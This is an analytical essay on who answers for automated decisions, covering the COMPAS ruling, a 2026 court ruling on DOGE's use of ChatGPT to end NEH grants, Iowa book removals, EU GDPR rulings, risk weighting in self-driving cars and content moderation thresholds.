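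The court required any report containing a COMPAS score to warn the judge that:

- the company treats its method as a trade secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether they rate too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- its designers intended it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

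The line between permitted and forbidden uses is hard to apply. A judge who finds that an offender can't live safely in the community will usually send the offender to prison, yet judges may use a score only in making that finding, not in deciding on prison. The court avoided the problem in this case by accepting the trial judge's later statement that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. Any judge can make such a statement, and a defendant has little chance of disproving it.

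The duty to give independent reasons is the most useful part of the ruling, because an appeal court can read those reasons and overturn a sentence that lacks them. But COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, so a judge who cites the offender's record as a reason independent of the score may be counting much of the same evidence twice.

The warnings do less to keep a judge answerable. They give her reasons to doubt the score but no guidance on how much to discount it, and they omit the fact that somebody chose the cutoff for "high risk". Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to explain on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any tool they considered. She complained that the justices did not understand COMPAS and had refused to hear from its maker, though "the court needed all the help it could get". Her rule would have made it easier to tell whether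 a judge had thought about the warnings.

### California asks its voters

In 2018 California's legislature passed a law to replace cash bail with risk assessments. Officials would have released most low-risk people before they saw a judge, while judges would still have ruled on those at high risk. The bail industry, which stood to lose its business, gathered enough signatures to force a referendum. In November 2020 about 56 per cent of voters rejected the law, which was on the ballot as Proposition 25.

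The referendum made the choice public, whereas Kentucky's legislators placed their recommendation inside a long criminal justice law. But it is difficult to know what the voters were rejecting. Some opponents wanted to keep cash bail, while several civil rights groups disliked cash bail but feared that the scores would be biased. The ballot gave voters no way to end cash bail without adopting risk scores.

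Voters also chose which system California should use, not how many detentions would be justified to prevent one rearrest. The law had left the choice of scoring tools to the courts, so even a vote in favour would not have settled the threshold for detention. Many California courts were already using risk scores alongside cash bail, and the vote did not stop them.

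## Do courts accept the machine as an excuse?

On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, held that classifications ChatGPT had produced for the American government were the government's own (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*). The classifications had helped to end more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports research, museums, archives and documentaries.

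### From a prompt to a termination notice

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. In a second order that day, he told them to stop funding what he called gender ideology. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) then reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A".

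On 12 March the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had created in the Executive Office of the President. Both were in their twenties, and neither had previous experience in government or in judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

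Fox then chose to run the grants that staff had marked "N/A" through ChatGPT. The American Council of Learned Societies, a federation of scholarly societies, sued over the terminations, and its *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) puts the number of these grants at 1,162. Fox submitted each description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and the government admitted in court that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT received only short descriptions from a spreadsheet, and neither man read the applications behind them.

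"Relate at all" is very broad, and an undefined "DEI" can cover almost anything. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of the oldest Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments. It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a reading programme in West Texas because that programme "focuses on veterans", even though the discussions did too. Fox took much the same view of what counted, since he thought any grant about a particular minority group was DEI.

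Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings. He counted a grant as DEI if staff had flagged it at all, even as low. The combined list had 1,057 grants and repeated ChatGPT's explanations word for word. He sent it to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, without telling him where the explanations came from. On 1 April McDonald asked DOGE to spare projects whose explanation showed no connection to DEI, but conceded that it was "your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

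Even a "no" from ChatGPT rarely saved a grant. DOGE presumed that about 400 grants were wasteful because the Biden administration had awarded them, although neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged them, and it spared only about 40. These figures imply that ChatGPT answered "yes" for roughly 760 of the 1,162 grants, and that about one in ten grants with a "no" survived, compared with none of those with a "yes".

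In early April, Fox sent the termination notices from an unofficial email account, with McDonald's name at the bottom. The standard letter cited the president's agenda and didn't mention ChatGPT.

### The excuse and the judge's answer

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds:

1. It violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by ending grants because of the viewpoint it saw in them and because of their association with the Biden administration.
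2. It violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to pick out grants.
3. DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants, because Congress had given power over them to the agency's chairperson.

The use of ChatGPT is relevant only to the first two. Even if Fox had read every application carefully, DOGE would still have lacked the authority to end any grant.

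By McMahon's account, the government suggested that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. In the passage she cites from its brief, the government argued more mildly that Fox only used ChatGPT to bring out how a grant might relate to DEI. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". This milder argument is the familiar defence of risk scores, that the software only informs the person who decides.

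McMahon found no sign that a person had decided anything after ChatGPT answered. The government could not give one example in which Fox read an explanation, disagreed with it and spared the grant. DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and set the criterion, so ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". McMahon compared blaming ChatGPT to an excuse that lawyers might try after filing briefs with citations a chatbot had invented, and noted that most of them accept their punishment instead. She also stated a general rule that when the government adopts a model's classifications as part of an official action, they count as the government's own under the Constitution.

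This leaves little room for a responsibility gap. Fox could not have predicted that ChatGPT would connect a Dutch colonial house with DEI, just as the maker of Matthias's lift could not have predicted a particular wait. But the lift acted by itself, whereas Fox had each answer in a spreadsheet and could have read it before anyone lost money.

The plaintiffs had unusually good evidence because ChatGPT had written its reasons in plain English. It classed a documentary about the Colfax massacre of 1873, in which a white mob killed Black citizens of Louisiana, as DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed, since the film was "focused on a singular race". A risk score comes without written reasons. When a policy doesn't mention race, people who challenge it under the Constitution generally have to prove that officials meant to discriminate. A county whose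 bail score produced more false alarms for Black defendants could say that it didn't mean to discriminate. McMahon's rule would make the county answerable for the score, but the challengers would still have to prove intent.

It also took the plaintiffs a long time to get that evidence. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed any use of AI. After McMahon ordered a proper search in December 2025, it produced about 3,700 more. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records that the two sides were still fighting over documents in February 2026, when she told them, "Produce the documents now." National associations with thousands of members could keep up such a long dispute, but a lone scholar who had lost a summer stipend probably could not, and might never have learned that ChatGPT was involved.

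The government's main excuse was that a person, McDonald, had made the final decisions, as the law required. McMahon did not believe it, and called McDonald's name on the notices a "fig leaf". Of the two excuses, this one comes closer to meeting the five conditions for agency laundering. A grant holder who read the notice would have thought that the head of the agency had judged her project. The use of ChatGPT could not have misled her in the same way, because she didn't know about it.

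The ruling may be overturned on appeal. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the Second Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, is considering whether the terminations violated equal protection. It could reverse McMahon on this question, or decide she had no power to hear the case, without disagreeing with her about ChatGPT. Even if she is right on everything, grant holders may have to sue again in another court to get their money, because her ruling declared the terminations unlawful but did not order the government to pay.

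### Was DOGE avoiding a quarrel?

Little suggests that DOGE turned to ChatGPT to avoid conflict. Trump had announced the policy in public orders, and DOGE later boasted on social media that it had cancelled the grants and saved $163 million. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE generally worked fast so that government employees could not stall. The need for speed is enough to explain why two men with about three weeks to get through more than a thousand descriptions used a chatbot. On this evidence, DOGE was mainly enforcing a policy that the government had already announced.

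But the announced policy did not settle the contested question of what scholarship counts as DEI. Trump's orders, like the Gramm-Rudman Act's deficit targets, set a goal without deciding the cases people would fight over. Fox left the term undefined and so passed that question to ChatGPT, and nobody at DOGE then had to explain in public why an edition of Roman laws counted as DEI. DOGE's social media post listed five cancelled grants, all on LGBTQ topics. Officials may have chosen these to avoid defending the stranger cancellations, although anyone advertising the policy to its supporters would probably have picked the same five.

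Congress had also answered part of the question by statute, telling the agency to support work that reflects the culture of minority and tribal communities and to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented. Fox's prompt treated qualities the law favored as faults. Settling values in public before anyone uses software therefore protects people only if whoever writes the prompt has to follow the public decision.

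### Nineteen library books in Iowa

A school district in Mason City, Iowa, had asked ChatGPT a much narrower question in 2023. A new state law required schools to remove library books that described or depicted a sex act, and the school year was about to start. Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent for curriculum, started with a list of frequently challenged books and dropped those challenged for reasons other than sexual content. For each remaining book that the district owned, it asked ChatGPT whether the book contained a description or depiction of a sex act. The district removed 19 titles from its shelves, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

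Exman told Popular Science that the district had more important things to do than protect children from books, but that it had to obey the law and wanted "a defensible process". She also argued that her narrow test kept more books on the shelves. That is plausible, because the law also required books to be "age-appropriate", and a nervous administrator could have used that phrase to remove many more.

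PEN America, which defends writers' freedom of expression, criticised the district's use of ChatGPT. The group counts a book as banned when administrators remove it because of its content, even if they do so to comply with a law. On that view, following an orderly procedure doesn't make removing *Beloved* more acceptable.

Exman's question was still better than Fox's. Legislators had already chosen the criterion, so she was asking ChatGPT mainly for a fact that anyone could check by opening the book. But ChatGPT was a poor way to find out, because its answers varied more than a librarian's would have with the book in hand. When Popular Science asked it a slightly different question, whether the same 19 titles contained explicit or sexual scenes, it reported such content in only four.

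Exman started from a list of challenged books, so a title was at risk only if somebody had already complained about it. The narrow approach she defended spared most of the library, but it also let the people who complain about books decide which ones the district would examine.

Exman's wish for "a defensible process" may have been anticipatory blame avoidance, but she described her method, answered reporters' questions under her own name and wrote about her part in The New York Times. Anyone who objected knew whom to ask and what she had done. When publishers and authors later sued over the removal of books in Iowa, they challenged the state's law, not the district's use of ChatGPT, so the case did not test whether a district can use the machine as an excuse.

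### When a score is already a decision

The question in McMahon was whose act a classification was, whereas European data protection law focuses on the person a decision affects. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

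An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole. A lender could have an employee approve whatever the credit score indicated, then say that a human had decided. Two companies can also divide the work so that neither seems to have made an automated decision. After a lender refused a loan to a woman with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and said that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

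The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a gap in the law would leave the woman without an explanation. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not have to, because the decision was the lender's.

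McMahon's American ruling held the user of the software responsible, while the European ruling also covers the company that produced the score. That would make it harder for a vendor that sets a default threshold to say that its customers make all the decisions.

But much depends on how heavily the organisation using the score relies on it. A bank that turns away nearly everyone with a low score clearly does. Virginia's judges often departed from the scores they were given, so a similar score might not count as a decision in Europe, where a separate directive with a similar rule covers criminal justice. An organisation could also train its staff to depart from the score occasionally, which would help it argue that the score was only advice.

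In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because the customer failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The judges held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in a form an ordinary person can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, but it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result.

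The judges also ruled that a company wanting to keep part of its method secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Loomis got much less in Wisconsin, where the court left the formula secret and ordered a written warning.

Neither European ruling would have helped the people in the two American cases much. The GDPR protects individuals whose personal data an organisation uses, not a museum that loses a grant or a pupil whose library removes *Beloved*.

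### Lawful choices that no one has to defend

A company can explain how its system reached a result without defending the values behind it. Suppose a customer learns that she would have got her phone contract if she had earned €200 more a month. She knows roughly where the income threshold is and can check whether the company has her income right. But the company does not have to tell her why it chose that threshold, or why avoiding one unpaid bill matters more to it than serving several customers who would have paid. Article 22 also lets a legislature authorise automated decisions if it includes safeguards, so a government with a legislative majority can authorise its own.

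American law gives governments similar discretion. When a policy involves neither fundamental rights nor suspect categories such as race, courts do not judge its "wisdom, fairness, or logic", a Supreme Court phrase that McMahon quotes. She accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. If a properly appointed NEH chairperson decided to spend more on military history and less on metalwork, followed the agency's procedures, and used a model to help sort the applications, the three grounds of her ruling would probably not apply.

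Administrative law requires federal agencies to give genuine reasons for important decisions, and McMahon cited a Supreme Court warning against contrived reasons. But she did not decide the plaintiffs' claims under that law, because recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether her court could hear them. Private companies have even more freedom. The Supreme Court has indicated, for example, that the Constitution protects a platform's own choices about which posts to display.

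Courts may also have no grounds to review a bail threshold. A county that adopts its vendor's default may not be breaking any law. A defendant can demand the judge's reasons for detaining him and appeal if they are inadequate, but he usually has no right to be told why the county chose that threshold. An official who says "the computer rated him high risk" will lose in court if the choice behind the rating was illegal, but only political pressure can make her defend a legal choice.

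## Can a value choice be found in a self-driving car?

A critic can look up the number a county uses as its bail threshold, even if no court will make the county defend it. A self-driving car that learned by copying human drivers may contain no such number, but it still divides risk between its occupants and everyone else on the road. If critics can't find that value choice, they can't contest it, and the claim that software is easier to inspect than officials is false for these cars.

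### The argument about crashes

The public debate began with rare emergencies. In June 2016 researchers launched the Moral Machine, an online game in which a self-driving car is about to crash and the player decides who dies. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Each session had 13 dilemmas, each with two possible outcomes. The game varied nine features, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers could then estimate how much each feature changed a character's chance of survival. Players most strongly favoured humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely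 to survive than old ones.

These preferences varied in strength between countries, which fell into three clusters. The preference for the young was weakest in an "Eastern" cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Players in a "Southern" cluster, mostly Latin America and places with French influence, favoured women and fit people more than players elsewhere did. Players in countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally. The players were volunteers, and the game specified who would die, which a real car can't predict with certainty.

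Germany had already rejected one of the strongest of these preferences. In June 2017 the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the federal transport minister, published rules for such cars. According to iMOVE Australia's summary, the rules forbid any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Awad and colleagues warned that a government taking this position would have to explain it, and would face a strong backlash when a car sacrificed children. The commission left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

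The German federal government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the bill for the 2021 law on autonomous driving, was meant to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular service. The law made the commission's ban binding. A car's accident-avoidance system must put human life above everything else, and if it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

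In October 2016, Mercedes-Benz's parent company, Daimler, disowned a manager's public answer about whom a self-driving car should save. Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, had told Car and Driver that if a car could be sure of preventing only one death, it should "save the one in the car". Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, took this to include sacrificing pedestrians. In the statement printed in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, Daimler said that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo, that neither programmers nor machines were entitled to weigh lives, and that German law forbade deciding for one person and against another. It promised to follow the law and whatever society found acceptable.

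German politicians settled one contested question openly, while Daimler declined to take a position. Jalopnik thought either answer would hurt the company, because putting occupants first would sound monstrous and putting pedestrians first would put off buyers. A company can reasonably say that the public should decide such a question. But Daimler also promised "the highest possible level of safety for all road users", which gives an engineer no guidance when making one person safer puts another at more risk.

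### Passing a cyclist

That conflict arises constantly in ordinary driving. Awad and colleagues observed that a car has to divide risk among the people on the road even when harm is only possible. Waymo was carrying passengers in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and provided about 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). On a great many of those rides the car will have passed a cyclist, though few if any will have involved a choice between two deaths.

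In an invented example, a car can pass close to the cyclist (position A) or swing wider and come nearer to oncoming traffic (position B). Every injury is equally serious, and the risks are injuries per million passes:

| | Risk to cyclist | Risk to occupant | Total, equal weights | Total, cyclist counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Position B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Counting both people's injuries equally favours A, but counting the cyclist's injury double favours B. If the cyclist's weight is w, the totals are 4w + 1 for A and 2w + 4 for B, which are equal when w is 1.5. Someone might give the cyclist's injury more weight because the occupant chose to bring a heavy machine onto the road, while someone else might weight both injuries equally. If each of Waymo's September rides in California had passed one cyclist at these invented risks, choosing A over B would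 have injured about three more cyclists and four or five fewer occupants.

Engineers can write such weights down. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that generates many possible paths, estimates each person's risk on each path (the probability of a collision times the likely harm), and picks the path with the lowest score. The score includes the average risk and the gap between people's risks. In the cyclist example, A has an average of 2.5 and a gap of 3, and B has an average of 3 and a gap of 2. If the two count equally, A scores 5.5 and B scores 5, so the planner picks B even though nobody's injury counts double.

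Geisslinger and colleagues' planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking would exceed it, the car stays behind the cyclist as long as that is safe, which delays the occupants. They point out that authorities already trade risk against travel time when they set speed limits.

They compared their planner with a "selfish" one, which considered only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the highest risks, their planner shifted some from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, and it reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by more than it increased the risk to the car. However, the simulated road users did not react to the car, and accidents did similar harm to people outside it under both planners. The researchers weighted every principle equally only as an example, and thought the real weights should come from a social consensus. Anyone who disliked the result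 could dispute a particular number.

Engineers can instead train a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. A network trained on human driving will tend to pass cyclists about where those drivers did. If they kept closer to the cyclist than to oncoming lorries, the network will tend to do the same, and no line of its code will specify how much a cyclist's injury counts. The bail model fitted to ten years of judges' decisions had the same problem, but drivers, unlike judges, are among the people at risk.

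Adding a weight during training doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), researchers trained simulated cars to limit either everyone's risk or only their own. With one type of network, the cars trained to limit everyone's risk occasionally put other people at slightly more risk than the cars trained to limit only their own.

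Another proposal, *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), would train a car's crash choices on human judgements of 200 collision scenarios. If the people making those judgements shared the Moral Machine players' preference for sparing the young, the car could learn to distinguish by age, which German law forbids.

### Working back from behaviour to weights

An outsider can still measure where a car drives. If a car takes position B in the example, and its behaviour minimises some weighted total of the two risks, it must weight the cyclist's risk at more than 1.5 times the occupant's. A second test can narrow the range. Suppose a parked van means that swinging wide lowers the cyclist's risk only from 4 to 3 and still raises the occupant's from 1 to 4. Swinging wide is then better only if the weight is above 3. A car that goes wide in the first test and stays close in the second therefore has a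 weight between 1.5 and 3.

A car can also choose any distance in between. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) describes a method for such continuous choices that doesn't require looking inside the software. If the chosen distance is the best one under some set of weights, a small change in either direction can't improve the weighted total. If moving 10 centimetres further out would lower the cyclist's risk by 0.2 per million and raise the occupant's by 0.3, the two effects balance when w × 0.2 = 0.3, so w, the weight on the cyclist's risk relative to the occupant's, is 1.5.

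Bontempi tried this on a simulated car with four hours to travel 250 kilometres, using ten different rules for its speed. The faster rules implied more weight on arriving on time relative to avoiding an accident. He also imagines a car trained on quiet roads in Arizona and sold in crowded Naples. An Italian who accepts its driving style implicitly puts less weight on human life than its designers did, because the same speed now endangers more people. A weight inferred from a car's driving in one place may therefore not hold in another.

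Researchers often use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate many weights at once. They list features such as speed and distance from other vehicles, assume the driver maximises a weighted sum of them, and look for the weights that make the recorded driving most likely. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) uses a related approach to explain individual decisions by vehicles. Other researchers infer how chatbots rank values from the chatbots' choices.

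Whether a tester can find a value choice in a self-driving car depends on which features the tester's model of driving includes. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) reports that a model reproduced human driving better once it included the inconvenience a driver causes to others. Without that feature, a tester might have mistaken courtesy for caution.

### Where such tests go wrong

A tester has to know the software's risk estimates as well as the car's behaviour. Suppose the tester puts the occupant's risk in B at 4 per million, but the software puts it at 2. Using the software's estimates, the weighted risk is 2w + 2 for B and 4w + 1 for A, so B is better whenever w is above 0.5. A car that weights everyone equally would choose B, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it favoured cyclists.

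The same problem makes the German ban hard to check. A tester could run one simulated scene twice, changing only a pedestrian's apparent age, and find that the car gives a child more room. The car's path could be identical whether it had learned that children are more likely to run into the road, which is a fact about risk, or that a child's injury is worse, which is a value judgement.

These methods also depend on the car doing what is best by its own weights, but cars make mistakes. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A failure to handle unusual scenes is a much more likely explanation, but someone applying these methods would conclude that Waymo placed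 little value on road workers and schoolchildren.

A neural network may not contain a single ratio, either. It might leave cyclists plenty of room by day and less in the rain, though no one chose that difference, and a software update could change both distances. Testers can repeat their measurements in different conditions, but they can't test every street.

Counting injuries instead would take too long. A researcher would need roughly 12 million passes in each position to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rate of 4 injuries per million passes from a rate of 2. Passing distances are much quicker to measure, but converting them into risks requires the estimates that the tester may get wrong.

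Even a rough result, such as a range of 1.5 to 3, would be enough to show a company that its cars do not treat all injuries alike. If the company then leaves the behaviour unchanged, it has made a decision that it can explain, and it can no longer say that the ratio merely came from the data.

### What regulators now require

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish safety principles and consider them when deciding whether to allow a vehicle on the road. The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation closed on 9 September and the final version is due to go to Parliament in 2027.

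The draft sets the standard at "careful and competent human drivers", which the department considers higher than that of the average driver. Under the sixth of its ten principles, cars should minimise risk to occupants and other road users while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Under the seventh, they should take particular care around those most at risk in a collision, such as cyclists and children.

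The tenth principle is the most relevant to cars that learn from people. Under it, any data developers use from human drivers should come from comparable places and adequately represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. That would exclude a lot of bad driving. But a sober, attentive driver may still pass close to a cyclist to stay clear of a lorry, and a car could copy that preference without breaking the principle.

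The department left explainability out of the principles, saying other parts of the regulatory system could deal with it better. It also rejected a numerical safety target, partly because British fleets will at first be too small for anyone to tell whether they have met one.

American rules give even less guidance on how cars should divide risk. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, a system Bode (2026) considers lax in *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*. Many of those standards concern equipment, such as mirrors and brake pedals. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (September 2026), the US Department of Transportation promised the first federal safety standards for the competency of automated vehicles.

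Jonathan Morrison, who heads the road safety agency responsible, told Bloomberg that he wanted objective tests so that a manufacturer could know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passed. In the report carried by Claims Journal, he said the agency would first ask for public comment and aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends. An objective test can check whether a car stops for a school bus, but engineers can't set a pass mark for how much room a cyclist should get at the occupants' expense until somebody decides how much that should be.

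Germany's 2021 law is still the most explicit about weighing people. The detailed approval rules are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a ministerial regulation amended by a law of May 2026. The law's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics addresses the Moral Machine's dilemmas, but it doesn't settle how closely a car may pass a cyclist, because riding a bicycle is a position in traffic and probably not a personal characteristic like age. The ethics commission also said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. That principle doesn't clearly cover the cyclist either, since she takes part in traffic too and a close pass exposes her to only a small risk.

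### Does a careful driver settle who bears the risk?

Suppose a careful human driver in the same spot would cause 6 injuries to cyclists and 5 to occupants per million passes. A self-driving car would cause 4 and 1 in position A, and 2 and 4 in position B. Both positions are safer for everyone than the human driver, so the car could meet the British standard in either, and the principle about disproportionate increases in risk doesn't favour one over the other.

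That principle matters if a human driver puts cyclists at less risk than the car does. If the human driver's risks were 3 to the cyclist and 5 to the occupant, a car in position A would cut total injuries from 8 to 5 but raise the cyclist's risk by a third. The transport secretary would then have to decide whether the increase was disproportionate, a word the draft does not define. The standard sets how safe a car must be overall but leaves much of the decision about who benefits until later.

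There are good reasons to postpone the value choice. When Britain's law commissions consulted on a standard, everyone agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. Agreeing on a minimum lets people with different principles accept the same cars, much as Sunstein recommends. The safety gains may also be large enough to matter more than how they are shared. The department cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, which found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists than with human drivers. Ministers have consulted the public repeatedly, so there is little sign that they chose the standard to avoid an argument.

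But cars will be passing cyclists in the meantime. If developers train them on human driving, those drivers' habits will determine by default how risk is divided between cyclists and occupants. A regulator could ask each developer to estimate the risks to both groups at the passing distance its cars use and at a wider one. The Act already requires the transport secretary to report on the fleet's safety every year. If the report listed injuries to occupants, cyclists and pedestrians separately, the public could argue about the division of risk, but only after people had been exposed to it.

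## Who answers for automated decisions about speech?

Makers of self-driving cars can let training data determine how much room a car gives a cyclist, but social media companies publish the rules their software applies. Facebook's Community Standards, for example, forbid hateful conduct, though what counts as hateful is still a contested value question. Two people can agree on what a post about immigrants says and who is likely to see it, but disagree about whether the harm to immigrants outweighs the poster's freedom to say it.

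### From a rule to a removal

Policy staff write a definition of hateful speech. Reviewers then read thousands of real posts and label each one as hateful or not. Engineers use the labels to train a classifier, a model that scores how likely a new post is to be hateful. Someone also sets the score above which the software removes a post without human review.

The labels matter as much as the definition, because the classifier learns from them. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) describes Perspective, a Google tool that rates how "toxic" a comment is. Its makers trained it on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that paid online workers had labelled for personal attacks and harassment. After the release, people found that it rated the single word "Arabs" 63 per cent toxic and "I love führer" 3 per cent, although nobody had written either judgement into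 a policy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people post a million messages a day on a platform and 10,000 of them break its rule on hateful speech:

| Software removes posts scoring above | Posts removed | Wrongly removed | Violations missed | Share of removals correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,000 | 250 | 5,250 | 95% |
| 70% | 8,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 88% |
| 50% | 11,000 | 2,200 | 1,200 | 80% |

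Raising the threshold from 70 to 90 per cent prevents 750 wrongful removals a day but leaves up 2,250 more hateful posts. By the formula used for needless detentions, a company that removes posts only above 90 per cent treats a wrongful removal as nine times as bad as a missed violation, while a company that uses 50 per cent treats them as equally bad. Anyone who rejects the company's definition of hateful speech would also count different posts as errors.

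Company employees choose the threshold for automatic removal and rarely publish it. Facebook has said that it used scores to decide which possible terrorist posts its specialists saw first, and that it removed a post automatically only when the tool's confidence level was high enough to make it more accurate than the specialists. Gorwa and colleagues could not find out how anyone audited such systems, or what rate of wrongful removals the companies accepted.

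### The companies' case

The best argument for automation is the volume of posts. In 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Within 24 hours, people had tried to upload copies to Facebook about 1.5 million times, and software had blocked about 1.2 million of them before they appeared. The software matched uploads against digital fingerprints of known copies, which is easier than judging a new post.

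Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports hundreds of billions of new items on Facebook and Instagram in three months. Looking at 200 billion items for five seconds each in that time would take more than half a million full-time reviewers. But this volume is a better reason to automate the search for posts that may break the rules than to automate the decisions about them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) mentions a quarter in which Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech. Having a person look at each of those for 30 seconds would have taken about 400 full-time reviewers, plus more to check posts that the software flagged by mistake.

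Software gives identical posts identical scores, while two tired reviewers might score them differently. But members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur that outsiders use as an insult, and scoring both uses alike treats the word consistently but ignores the difference in meaning. Automation can also spare moderators, many of them contractors in poorer countries, from looking at the worst material, though executives would still have to defend the rules.

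### Does automation hide the politics again?

By 2020 journalists, researchers and campaigners had turned content moderation into a public issue, and governments were demanding a say in the rules. Gorwa and colleagues feared that automation would reverse this. If software removed unpleasant speech smoothly enough, people might stop noticing that anyone was choosing what to remove, much as they have stopped thinking about spam filters. Companies could also use the software's scientific image to present their decisions as non-negotiable.

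Facebook boasted of proactively removing 99.6 per cent of terrorist propaganda. That figure does not establish who counts as a terrorist, and the company reported removals only for content related to ISIS and al-Qaeda. A more accurate classifier would not have settled that question. Facebook's rules at one time protected racial groups but not subgroups such as black children, and software that applied those rules without error would still have left those subgroups unprotected.

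The prediction has only partly come true. The rules are as political as ever. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from suppressing certain speech, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. The thresholds have attracted much less attention, perhaps because outsiders don't know what they are.

### What language models change

A company can give a language model its written policy and a post, and ask whether the post breaks the policy. Staff can then change the policy by editing a paragraph instead of relabelling thousands of posts. The model can also write a reason for each decision, though that reason may not describe how it reached its answer. The model relies on its training to fill in anything the policy leaves undefined.

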